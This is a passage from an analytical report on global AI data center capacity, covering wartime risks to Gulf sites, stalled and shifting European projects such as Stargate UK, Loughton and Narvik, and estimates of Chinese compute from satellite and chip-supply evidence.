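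Egypt Independent reported further problems at Amazon's Bahrain site later in March. In July, after Iran claimed missile strikes, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still degraded in September, six months after the first attack.

These were general cloud facilities, not known frontier clusters. But Iran has made clear that it also regards AI sites as targets. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran justified the attacks by citing American support for the Gulf's AI industry. In March, the Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets. The companies included Oracle, Microsoft and Cisco, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service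 财联社.

In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map that purported to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. The location had not been public, though a campus this large would be hard to hide from satellites for long.

### One campus or many sites

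On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four people with knowledge of the matter said the 5 GW would now probably come from a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses and underground facilities, and might put the most sensitive systems, such as military ones, inside mountains in the north and north-east, far from the original site. Other likely measures were blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

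G42 responded that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review". The Reuters report is consistent with the continued construction because the two mostly concern different parts of the project. An industry executive and another person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead with added protection and that the rest would probably be dispersed. The two buildings finished in December are part of the first phase. The UAE can complete the 1 GW cluster near Al Dhafra and still put the other 4 GW elsewhere.

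Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision on the new plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. Khazna is mobilizing for the "next phase", which could mean more buildings for the 1 GW cluster or the first of the dispersed sites. The Ajman data center does not show which, because a building so close to delivery in December must have been under way well before September.

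Spreading the capacity across several sites would keep it in the same country and would not necessarily rule out frontier training. If the UAE divided 4 GW equally among eight sites, each would have 500 MW, a little less than Microsoft's campus near Atlanta. A signal would cross the few hundred kilometers between sites in one or two milliseconds, so distance alone would not stop a company from training a model across several of them.

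The main benefit of dispersing data centers is that one strike could destroy only a small part of the total capacity. The main drawback is that the UAE would have more places to defend. Soliman, who recommended dispersed sites in May, describes two ways to protect them. Air defenses around each data center would cost more with every added site. A national defense system would cover them all, but it would have to stop nearly every attack over a much larger area.

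Hardening buildings is cheaper than putting data halls underground or installing missile interceptors. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that added protection such as perimeter walls could raise costs by 5 to 7 percent. If this applies to construction costs and a 100 MW site costs $1 billion to build, as at Al-Saad, the protection would add $50 million to $70 million, or up to a fifth of the UAE's lead over the United States in the Carnegie model.

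### Whether the war undermines Gulf hosting

Soliman argues that the attacks failed in their purpose, because the Gulf still has the capital, energy and location that made it attractive. Sovereign wealth funds can wait decades for a return, and under many agreements the Gulf states pay for construction, which lowers the risk for American tenants. He also points to Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under constant threat of invasion.

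Soliman's argument about capital is partly right. MGX raised $49 billion for AI investments in July, in the middle of the war, and the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. But he overstates his case when he writes that no other class of investor will spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing. American hyperscalers are spending that much at home, and although they want Gulf money, the largest can build without it.

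The argument that location justifies building 5 GW in the Gulf is weaker. Soliman says a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast, and that this difference determines whether a service feels instant. But if a chatbot takes ten seconds to write an answer, running it in the Gulf would shorten the wait by at most 2 percent.

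Energy is the Gulf's strongest advantage, and so far the war has not removed it, though Soliman acknowledges that heavy attacks on power plants could. Even an undamaged cluster that serves users abroad would lose much of its use if its undersea cables failed. Before the war, CSIS warned about the cables that run through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, off Yemen. In 2024, four cables in the Red Sea were cut, which disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

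Soliman also thinks the Gulf's air defenses performed well enough to make protecting data centers feasible. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones had hit something. About 95 percent of the drones did no direct damage, but Iran can send many at one target. If each drone independently had a 5 percent chance of getting through, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one in a group of 20 did.

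The true rate may also have been worse. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of drone strikes. One drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, but limited damage can take services offline for months, as Amazon's long disruption shows.

Skeptics worry more about whether tech companies will commit to using Gulf data centers than about the host countries' commitment. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* describes a loss of confidence in a region that had offered data center builders power, capital and friendly governments. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Egypt Independent that the war was leaving investment "up in the air" because data center operators had mostly prepared for cyberattacks, not missiles. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University,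 expects hyperscalers to hedge by spreading their sites around the world. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the largest Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

So far the evidence supports Soliman on construction. Khazna finished its buildings during the war, and Humain started work at Oxagon. The evidence about tenants is weaker, because Khazna began its buildings when the Gulf still looked safe. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but international ones were split, with some waiting to see what happens.

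American companies have more choice than their Gulf hosts about where to build. A UAE fund that wants AI capacity at home has to accept the risk of Iranian missiles, while OpenAI can put the same chips in Texas if it can find the power. The two new Saudi deals for American customers, one with an unnamed company and one with Amazon, are for at most 50 MW each. A company could lose a site of that size without losing much of its capacity, which is not true of a gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi.

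## United Kingdom, European Union and Norway

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Companies and governments have announced far more European capacity, but OpenAI paused its British project and never signed for its Norwegian one, Microsoft left a site near London that can't get enough power, and the European Union's own program has been slow to start.

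### How much capacity Europe has

The forecast in Europe 2031 is higher. Its list of European AI data centers implies about 2 GW by the end of 2026, which would be nearly 2.5 million H100e if all the chips were like Abilene's. New Carlisle has 818,000 H100e. The European data centers would have only that much computing capacity if they averaged about 400 H100e per megawatt, a third of Abilene's figure.

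Older chips could explain some of the gap, but the two estimates also differ in scope. Phillips-Robins and colleagues considered only major sites, while Europe 2031 includes sites as small as 10 MW. Europe 2031's total is also a projection to the end of the year, and some projects have been delayed. The first buildings at Narvik, in northern Norway, are now due in 2027. If the projection counted the 230 MW once planned there for 2026, that delay alone removes more than a tenth of the total.

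Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW across the continent by 2031, with 37 percent of it in France and 9 percent each in Norway and Germany. France alone would have nearly 8 GW, about four times what all of Europe is estimated to have now. The forecast assumes that most announced projects will go ahead, but British projects so far give little reason to expect this.

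### Isambard-AI and the AI Growth Zones

Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has been fully operational since July 2025. The government funded it for researchers. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about equal to an H100, and Abilene has nearly 190 times as much computing capacity. The government wants to expand public AI research computing twentyfold by 2030, but twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would be about a tenth of what Abilene has now.

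For larger sites, the government relies on private investors. In January 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it promises developers faster planning decisions and grid connections. It asked for sites that could reach at least 500 MW by 2030 and has since chosen zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

A zone is a promise of help to whoever builds there, so its size is a weak predictor of how many chips it will have. The north-east zone, for example, was to host Stargate UK, OpenAI's main British project. The project's announced size was far below 500 MW, and OpenAI paused it seven months after announcing it.

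### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and rents out Nvidia chips. The plan was for 8,000 chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* places the sites affected by the pause in the growth zone around North Tyneside and Blyth, and says the project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government.

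The project was small by OpenAI's standards. If the chips were Blackwells, 8,000 of them would provide about 20,000 H100e and need 17 MW of IT power. All 31,000 would provide about 78,000 H100e, or 4.5 percent of what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025.

The project had a partly political purpose. It was supposed to support "sovereign compute", which Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes as systems that process sensitive data within the country's borders.

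OpenAI paused Stargate UK on April 9, 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web and Computer Weekly reported that the regulation was mainly copyright. OpenAI gave no date for a restart.

The energy argument has some merit. In the Carnegie model, paying British rather than American electricity prices reduces a data center's value by roughly 9 percent. The government had offered a discount to data centers in some growth zones, but in the north-east the discount was to be at most £14 per megawatt-hour, far less than the difference between British and American prices.

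Still, British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. Copyright is a weaker explanation, because the dispute is mostly about training models on protected works without permission, and OpenAI could train its models in Texas and run them in North Tyneside.

OpenAI's finances probably mattered more. Bloomberg describes the pause as part of an effort to control spending before a public listing, and Computer Weekly also suggests wider uncertainties may have caused it. Less than a week later, it emerged that OpenAI had not signed for its planned capacity in Norway either, where electricity is cheap.

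OpenAI may also have done little work on the British plan. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that the company apparently had not visited a key site before announcing the project.

### Loughton

Nscale's other large British project is at Loughton in Essex, on the edge of London. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft by the first quarter of 2027, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). The site would have started with 50 MW and could have grown to 90 MW.

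That is about 2.2 kW per chip, close to the 2.1 kW per Blackwell chip at Abilene. With Blackwell chips, the site would have had about 58,000 H100e, more than ten times Isambard-AI's capacity. Loughton and a complete Stargate UK together would have had about a sixth of New Carlisle's current capacity.

Nscale's Loughton data centre had funding, planning permission and an agreed 90 MW grid connection, but National Grid could not connect it in time, according to The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on*. By July 2026 Nscale was reportedly talking to Bloom Energy about solid oxide fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. The cells would power the site until the grid connection was ready, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026).

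By late September, the possible wait had extended to the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). This makes fuel cells much harder to justify, because Loughton would have to run on gas at British prices for about three years or more. In the Carnegie model, doubling gas prices adds only $20 million to the costs of an American site with its own generators, because the site burns gas only until it is connected to the grid.

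Microsoft ended its agreement in October 2026, according to The Telegraph. The newspaper gave no reason, and Microsoft did not comment (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*). The most likely reason is the three-year grid delay. Chips have a four-year life in the Carnegie model, so the hardware planned for 2027 would have been nearly obsolete by the time the site could run it.

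Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" but says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. If the problem affects the whole region, other developers near London will face similar waits, and Britain will depend more on the growth zones in the north, Wales and Scotland.

| British project | Announced size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 chips | Operating since July 2025 |
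| Stargate UK, north-east England | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation |
| Loughton, Essex | 23,040 chips, 50 MW, later up to 90 MW | Microsoft left in October 2026; no adequate grid power until the 2030s |
| AI Growth Zones | At least 500 MW per site sought by 2030 | Zones chosen; OpenAI's part of the north-east zone paused |

### Narvik, from OpenAI to Microsoft

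OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as its first European data center project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a campus near Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, with 230 MW of capacity and possibly 290 MW more. The campus was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker each expected to own half, with OpenAI as an initial customer.

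OpenAI wanted to lease roughly half of the first 230 MW at Stargate Norway, according to Quartz (2026), but did not reach an agreement with Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there instead. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion at the site, so it has probably reserved most of the 230 MW.

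*Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September 2026, although Microsoft had replaced it. OpenAI's models may still run at Narvik, because Microsoft sells access to them through its own cloud, but Microsoft would decide whether they do.

Narvik will miss the original target for the end of 2026, because its first buildings are not due until 2027. Microsoft's additional chips also start in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent has begun work on three buildings totalling 100 MW, less than half of the first 230 MW, and plans to finish them in 2027.

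The Narvik campus could still become one of Europe's largest. If the 230 MW is IT power and the chips perform like those planned for Shackelford County, Texas, the campus would have about 600,000 H100e. That is nearly three-quarters of what New Carlisle has today and about ten times what Nscale had planned for Loughton.

Nscale supplies Microsoft at Narvik and was supposed to do so at Loughton. Both projects lost a customer, but at Narvik, where power was available, another customer stepped in immediately. At Loughton, nobody had replaced Microsoft by the time its exit became public, and a new tenant would face the same wait for a grid connection.

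### What hydropower and cold air are worth

Electricity is cheap in northern Norway partly because it is hard to send elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* lists Narvik's plentiful hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. The region produces more power than it uses, and the lines can't carry all of the surplus to places with higher prices, so the local price stays well below the European average. A data center can use the power locally and send its results out through fiber, which is much easier to build than a high-voltage line.

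In a cool climate, outside air can do more of the cooling, so a data center needs less electricity for chillers. This advantage is small, though companies mention it often. In the Carnegie model, a hot climate reduces a data center's value by only $60 million out of $10 billion, and a cold climate is unlikely to add much more than that.

Cheap power is worth more, though less than one might expect. In the same model, halving the American electricity price would add about $220 million to the value of a 100 MW data center, but a delay of about four months would cancel that gain. Narvik's chips are more than four months behind OpenAI's original schedule.

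Abundant available power is therefore a better reason to build in Norway than a low price. But that advantage is shrinking as more companies ask for grid connections. Nscale also wants to build a data center of up to 1 GW at Hemnes, farther south in the same county. Valle (2026) reports in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that Norway's grid queue is so full that someone else would have to drop out before Nscale could connect the site. Each new data center also uses up some of the surplus that keeps the local price low.

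### Norway as host, lender and regulator

Nscale raised $790 million for the Narvik campus from lenders including Export Finance Norway, the state's export credit agency. Such credit is meant to support projects that use Norwegian power and labor, according to The Next Web (2026). Norway therefore has a financial interest in a site whose computing power goes to an American company.

Norway also regulates the site. In September 2026 its energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale that it might impose coercive fines. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports that, in NVE's view, Nscale started building before delivering a required analysis of how others might use the data center's waste heat. The case shows that a host government can put pressure on a frontier developer's supplier through ordinary laws unrelated to AI.

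Norwegian companies also have a role in running the campus. Nscale is now solely in charge of the project after the consolidation of its joint venture with Aker, according to ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*. But it has formed another venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities there, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. Power and cooling staff will therefore work partly for a Norwegian company.

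Nscale's older Norwegian site has fallen behind schedule even with power available. The site, a group of modular data centers at Glomfjord, also runs on hydropower. In October 2026 only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW was running, according to Dina. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) puts the delay at six months. Wheatley mentions cooling system leaks, regulatory problems and a fire at a Norwegian Nscale site, apparently this one.

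At the end of August, Nscale had about 25,000 of its 461,000 contracted chips (5 percent) active across all its sites, so its contracts are poor evidence of how much computing capacity Europe has.

### Skien, Finland and Sweden

Google builds and owns its Nordic data centers. It started work on a campus near Skien, in southern Norway, in 2024, with an initial investment of €600 million and a planned opening in 2026. It already had a seawater-cooled data center in a former paper mill at Hamina, Finland. Google uses its sites for search, video and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so estimating their frontier AI capacity from their total power would give too high a figure.

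Finland also ranks among the top five of the ten countries in the Carnegie model as a place to build. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, rents out AI chips from a site at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, which it has been expanding to 75 MW.

Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would install 20,000 advanced chips at its existing Swedish data centers within two years. In 2025, the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a much larger project, a 750 MW AI campus at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm. If Brookfield completes it, the campus would have more than three times the power of Narvik's first stage.

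### Mistral's own clusters

Mistral, a Paris-based AI developer, has begun to buy its own chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a 44 MW data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. It planned to have the site running by mid-2026. It also plans to open a 23 MW site in Borlänge, Sweden, in 2027 with the Swedish company EcoDataCenter.

The French chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, more than six times the capacity of Isambard-AI but only 2 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The two sites together have less than a third of the power planned for the first stage at Narvik.

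Mistral can therefore train and run models on its own hardware in Europe, but at a much smaller scale than its American competitors. A European government that wants the largest available models will have to get them from a company that trains them outside Europe, unless Mistral can match them with far less compute.

### The gigawatt campus near Paris

In May 2025, Mistral, Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX announced a campus in France planned to reach 1.4 GW. The partners chose Fouju, a village southeast of Paris, and planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028.

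The campus follows an agreement between France and the UAE for €30 billion to €50 billion of AI investment. Unlike the Gulf, France can offer investors a large nuclear fleet on a strong grid. It is also out of range of Iran's attacks, so a war in the Gulf would not damage MGX's AI infrastructure in France.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that gigawatt projects in countries such as France will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. The American campuses of late 2026 support this. Colossus 2 already has 1.2 GW of IT power, while Fouju will probably open in stages, as most large campuses do. Newer chips will do more computing per watt by then, but American companies will have them too.

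How much control Europeans have over the campus will depend on the owners' agreement and the tenants. Mistral and Bpifrance are French, while MGX is one of Abu Dhabi's state investors and Nvidia is American. France can regulate the site whoever owns it, but investors who provide most of the money usually get a say in who rents the chips.

### Sines

Sines, a port south of Lisbon, is the other European location with a gigawatt-scale plan. The developer Start Campus plans to build 1.2 GW there. According to The Next Web (2026), Nscale has promised Microsoft more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips at the site, with the first due in late 2027. That is about twice the number in Microsoft's April deal at Narvik.

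Wheatley reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's Portuguese project was believed to be on track. It is due to start in late 2027, so it could still be delayed, and Nscale has to raise money for several other sites at the same time. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

Portugal would gain a large cluster, but Portuguese users might get little of its computing power, because Microsoft can serve all of Europe from Sines.

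### The AI Gigafactories program

The EU's main response to American campuses is the AI Gigafactories program, which the European Commission announced in February 2025. The Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to support four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Nscale, OpenAI and Aker also promoted their Narvik project as Europe's first "AI gigafactory", but it is separate from the EU program, and Norway is not an EU member.

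Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the European Commission's progress with Oracle's at Abilene. In June 2025, Oracle's first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene, and the Commission had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. By December, Abilene had an estimated 100,000 chips running, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it had put off until early 2026 and then delayed again. By June 2026, nobody had begun construction under the Commission's program.

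The Abilene site added about as many chips in six months as the EU plans for a whole gigafactory. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because builders at Abilene had started clearing land a year before the chips arrived, while the Commission was starting from nothing and has to treat its member states even-handedly. Even so, companies that want to rent chips won't wait for the EU to catch up.

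Five gigafactories with 100,000 Blackwell chips each would have about 1.26 million H100e in total. This is somewhat less than Colossus 2 has now, though chips bought in 2028 would provide considerably more. The sites would be spread across several countries, so no single one would be among the world's largest.

JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, is currently the largest publicly owned AI machine in the EU. It has about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips and serves science and research projects. Its capacity is less than 3 percent of Abilene's.

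Europe 2031 also considers a more ambitious policy, under which Europe would reach 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031 instead of about 5 percent. Even if governments had adopted it in 2026, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 and 2031. Former industrial sites in Germany and Poland might speed this up, since some already have gigawatt grid connections. They would save the most time in Germany, the slowest of the ten countries in the Carnegie model.

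Europe 2031 assumes that chip factories are already producing close to their limit, so such a policy would mostly move chips to Europe from elsewhere. The paper expects the American share to fall by about 9 percentage points. European governments would have to persuade American companies to build in Europe rather than at home, or outbid them for Nvidia's chips.

### One government or two

At least two governments have authority over an American-owned site in Europe, those of the host country and the United States. When a European company owns the chips and an American company uses them, a third government may also have authority.

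| Site | Owner or supplier of the chips | User | Governments with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's campus, Skien | Google | Google | Norway, United States |
| Narvik | Nscale | Microsoft | Norway, United Kingdom, United States |
| Sines | Nscale | Microsoft | Portugal, United Kingdom, United States |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | Mistral | Mistral | France |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | Researchers | United Kingdom |

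The EU also sets rules for data centers and AI in France and Portugal, and Norway applies many of them as a close partner.

In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee under oath that American authorities would never get French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. EU data protection law limits what companies may hand over on the order of a foreign court, so a company can be unable to obey both EU law and an American order. That law covers personal data, however, and would do little to protect a model's weights.

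The owner's nationality matters most if the US government orders a company to stop serving a country. Google would have to comply at Skien, where it owns the chips and is their only user, so the whole AI operation could stop. At Narvik, Microsoft might have to leave, but Nscale would still have the chips and could look for another customer. Nscale is incorporated in England and Wales, and its planned listing in New York would not make it an American company.

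Nscale's independence is limited in practice, though. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of the value of its contracts, and the largest contract is for a campus in West Virginia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. A British company with so much of its future business in the United States would hesitate to defy the American government over a site in Norway.

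Hosting also gives European governments some leverage. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict AI access for a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. American-owned chips in Europe could offer some of the same protection, since the host government can cut their power or seize them. But doing so would deter later investors, and the government would still lack the models, which the developer can withdraw.

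Even Mistral's sites depend on American decisions, because their chips come from Nvidia. The United States has no direct authority over a French company in France, but it can require licenses for future chip supplies to Mistral. The November 2026 export rule also limits how much computing power Mistral can provide to Chinese companies without a license. If new supplies stopped, Mistral could keep running its existing chips for some years, but it would eventually have to replace them.

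## China, Malaysia, India and other Asian hosts

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI has found in Asia is in Malaysia. It has more computing capacity than five of the known Chinese sites combined. China can build and power data centers quickly but is short of advanced chips, so some of its developers rent capacity abroad. India, Japan and South Korea have large projects, most of which are still being planned or under construction.

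### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. Two more followed in May and August 2026. Epoch can tell that a finished building is in use partly because spinning cooling fans leave colored traces in satellite images. The campus now has 170 MW of IT power, and its Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

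Huawei's chips at Horinger provide about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Matching Colossus 2 with the same Huawei chips would require about 3.1 GW of IT power instead of 1.2 GW.

China could probably find the electricity for a site the size of Colossus 2, but the chips would be much harder to get. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Huawei's 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations, as most AI chips can, it equals 0.76 H100s, and matching Colossus 2 would take 1.9 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026. Their combined computing capacity would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the capacity Nvidia will ship.

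In a report of November 6, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7 percent as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 in Memphis. This is consistent with Epoch's earlier figure of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2 (81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 = 7.3 percent). Epoch has since raised that figure to 1,475,000, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent. Epoch expects a fourth building at Horinger to be running in late December, which would bring the ratio back to 7 percent if Colossus 2's capacity did not change.

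Horinger probably has less than 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's training capacity. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that one Nvidia GB300 chip does as much training work as eight to ten Huawei 910Cs, because large Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. The ratio based on rated performance is only about 3.3. If the training estimate is right, Horinger has about 2 percent of Colossus 2's training capacity. For inference, they estimate a ratio of three to five, close to the rated figure.

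Horinger's next expansion will do less computing per watt than the existing buildings. Epoch expects a building in early 2028 with room for 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, and assumes that 76 percent of the racks will be full, which is the reported rate for the area. The building would add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt. The 950DT has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 and is slower than the 910C it follows. Huawei shrank the processor, probably because smaller ones are easier to make without defects at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it now depends on.

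### Z.ai's gigawatt

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had finished a data center of about 1 GW that uses only Chinese chips. Part of it was already running, and it is meant for training Z.ai's most advanced models, according to TechNode (2026). The company also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. It did not disclose the data centre's location, so outsiders can't easily check its account against satellite images.

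The site could plausibly have a finished 1 GW building, but it is not plausible that it has 1 GW of chips running. At Horinger's rate, a full gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Even if the figure refers to facility power, the site would need more than a third of that output. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek want the same chips. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that China can put up a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

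Z.ai's finances are another reason for doubt. Epoch's cost estimates for Chinese sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, including chips, so a full gigawatt would cost around $38 billion. Z.ai was on track for annual revenue of $1 billion and had recently raised billions from investors. The site is best counted as partly operating, with an unknown and probably small share of its final capacity running.

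### ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The largest Chinese site with a detailed public estimate is at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. VNET, a data center company, owns the campus and describes it as oriented toward large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the chips' owner and user but marks both roles as speculative.

| Site | Host country | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
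|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab | China | Huawei 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | Huawei chips and Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Nvidia H100 and B300 | 473 | 584,000 | 1,235 |
| Colossus 2 | United States | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |

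Epoch projects that Ulanqab will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in late 2027, still with 910C chips. This looks too high. The expansion would need about 350,000 more 910Cs. In its report on Huawei, Epoch expects only 430,000 of them in 2026, after which the stock of parts runs out, so this one campus would have to take four-fifths of the supply. If the new buildings used the 950DT at the rate projected for Horinger, the total would be closer to 250,000 H100e.

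Alibaba's Zhangbei campus is part of "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a 2021 national program that steers data centers toward regions with spare energy, which in Zhangbei is wind and solar power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates the campus's last three buildings to about January 2026. In a satellite image from December 2025, some cooling units still had snow in their fan holes, which suggests they were not running.

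Alibaba also designs its own chips, called Zhenwu. In April 2026, Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Telecom opened a data center in southern China with 10,000 of them (Joshi, 2026, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*).

What is known about DeepSeek's capacity comes mostly from a leaked transcript of a July 2026 session in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. That is about 10,000 H100e, or 1 percent of Abilene's capacity. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the chips would need about 23 MW and could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of the later stages of training. They find no proof that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage in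 which a model learns from text, and think it still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from Meituan, a food delivery company that says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer from the memory limits Meituan described that the chips were similar to the 910B, and they estimate that the final run took about 33 days. A cluster of that kind would have roughly 19,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Horinger's capacity. LongCat 2.0 is competent but well behind the leading models.

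### What open sources miss

The DeepSeek and Meituan disclosures give chip counts but not locations. Satellite images show the buildings at Ulanqab, but outsiders can only guess who the tenant is. Outsiders rarely know the site, the chips and the user together, so an estimate of any Chinese developer's total capacity would be little more than a guess.

China's national total is better known. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second for June 2025 and a projection of 1,037 quintillion by the end of that year from the market research firm IDC. An H100 does 989 trillion such operations per second, so these figures are equivalent to about 800,000 and 1.05 million H100s. IDC's projection is close to the roughly 1 million H100e that Epoch's sales data imply for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

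The agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, although it could be partly luck. The official count may include old or idle chips and probably leaves out chips companies obtained illegally. The sites in the table and a smaller one owned by Envision Galaxy total about 340,000 H100e. At least two-thirds of China's AI compute is therefore in places Epoch has not yet mapped.

The Chinese government is also trying to learn more about the country's AI computing capacity. Liu reports in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* that officials told the largest technology companies to build new AI data centers in specific locations where authorities can monitor them more closely. Companies that build elsewhere can expect to wait longer for licenses. If the policy works, Chinese capacity will become more concentrated, which should also make it easier for foreign analysts to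 find.

### Buying Nvidia's chips legally

In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million AI chips to China, five times as many as Huawei reportedly made that year. Most of the Nvidia chips were weakened export versions such as the H20, according to Blablová and Rahman.

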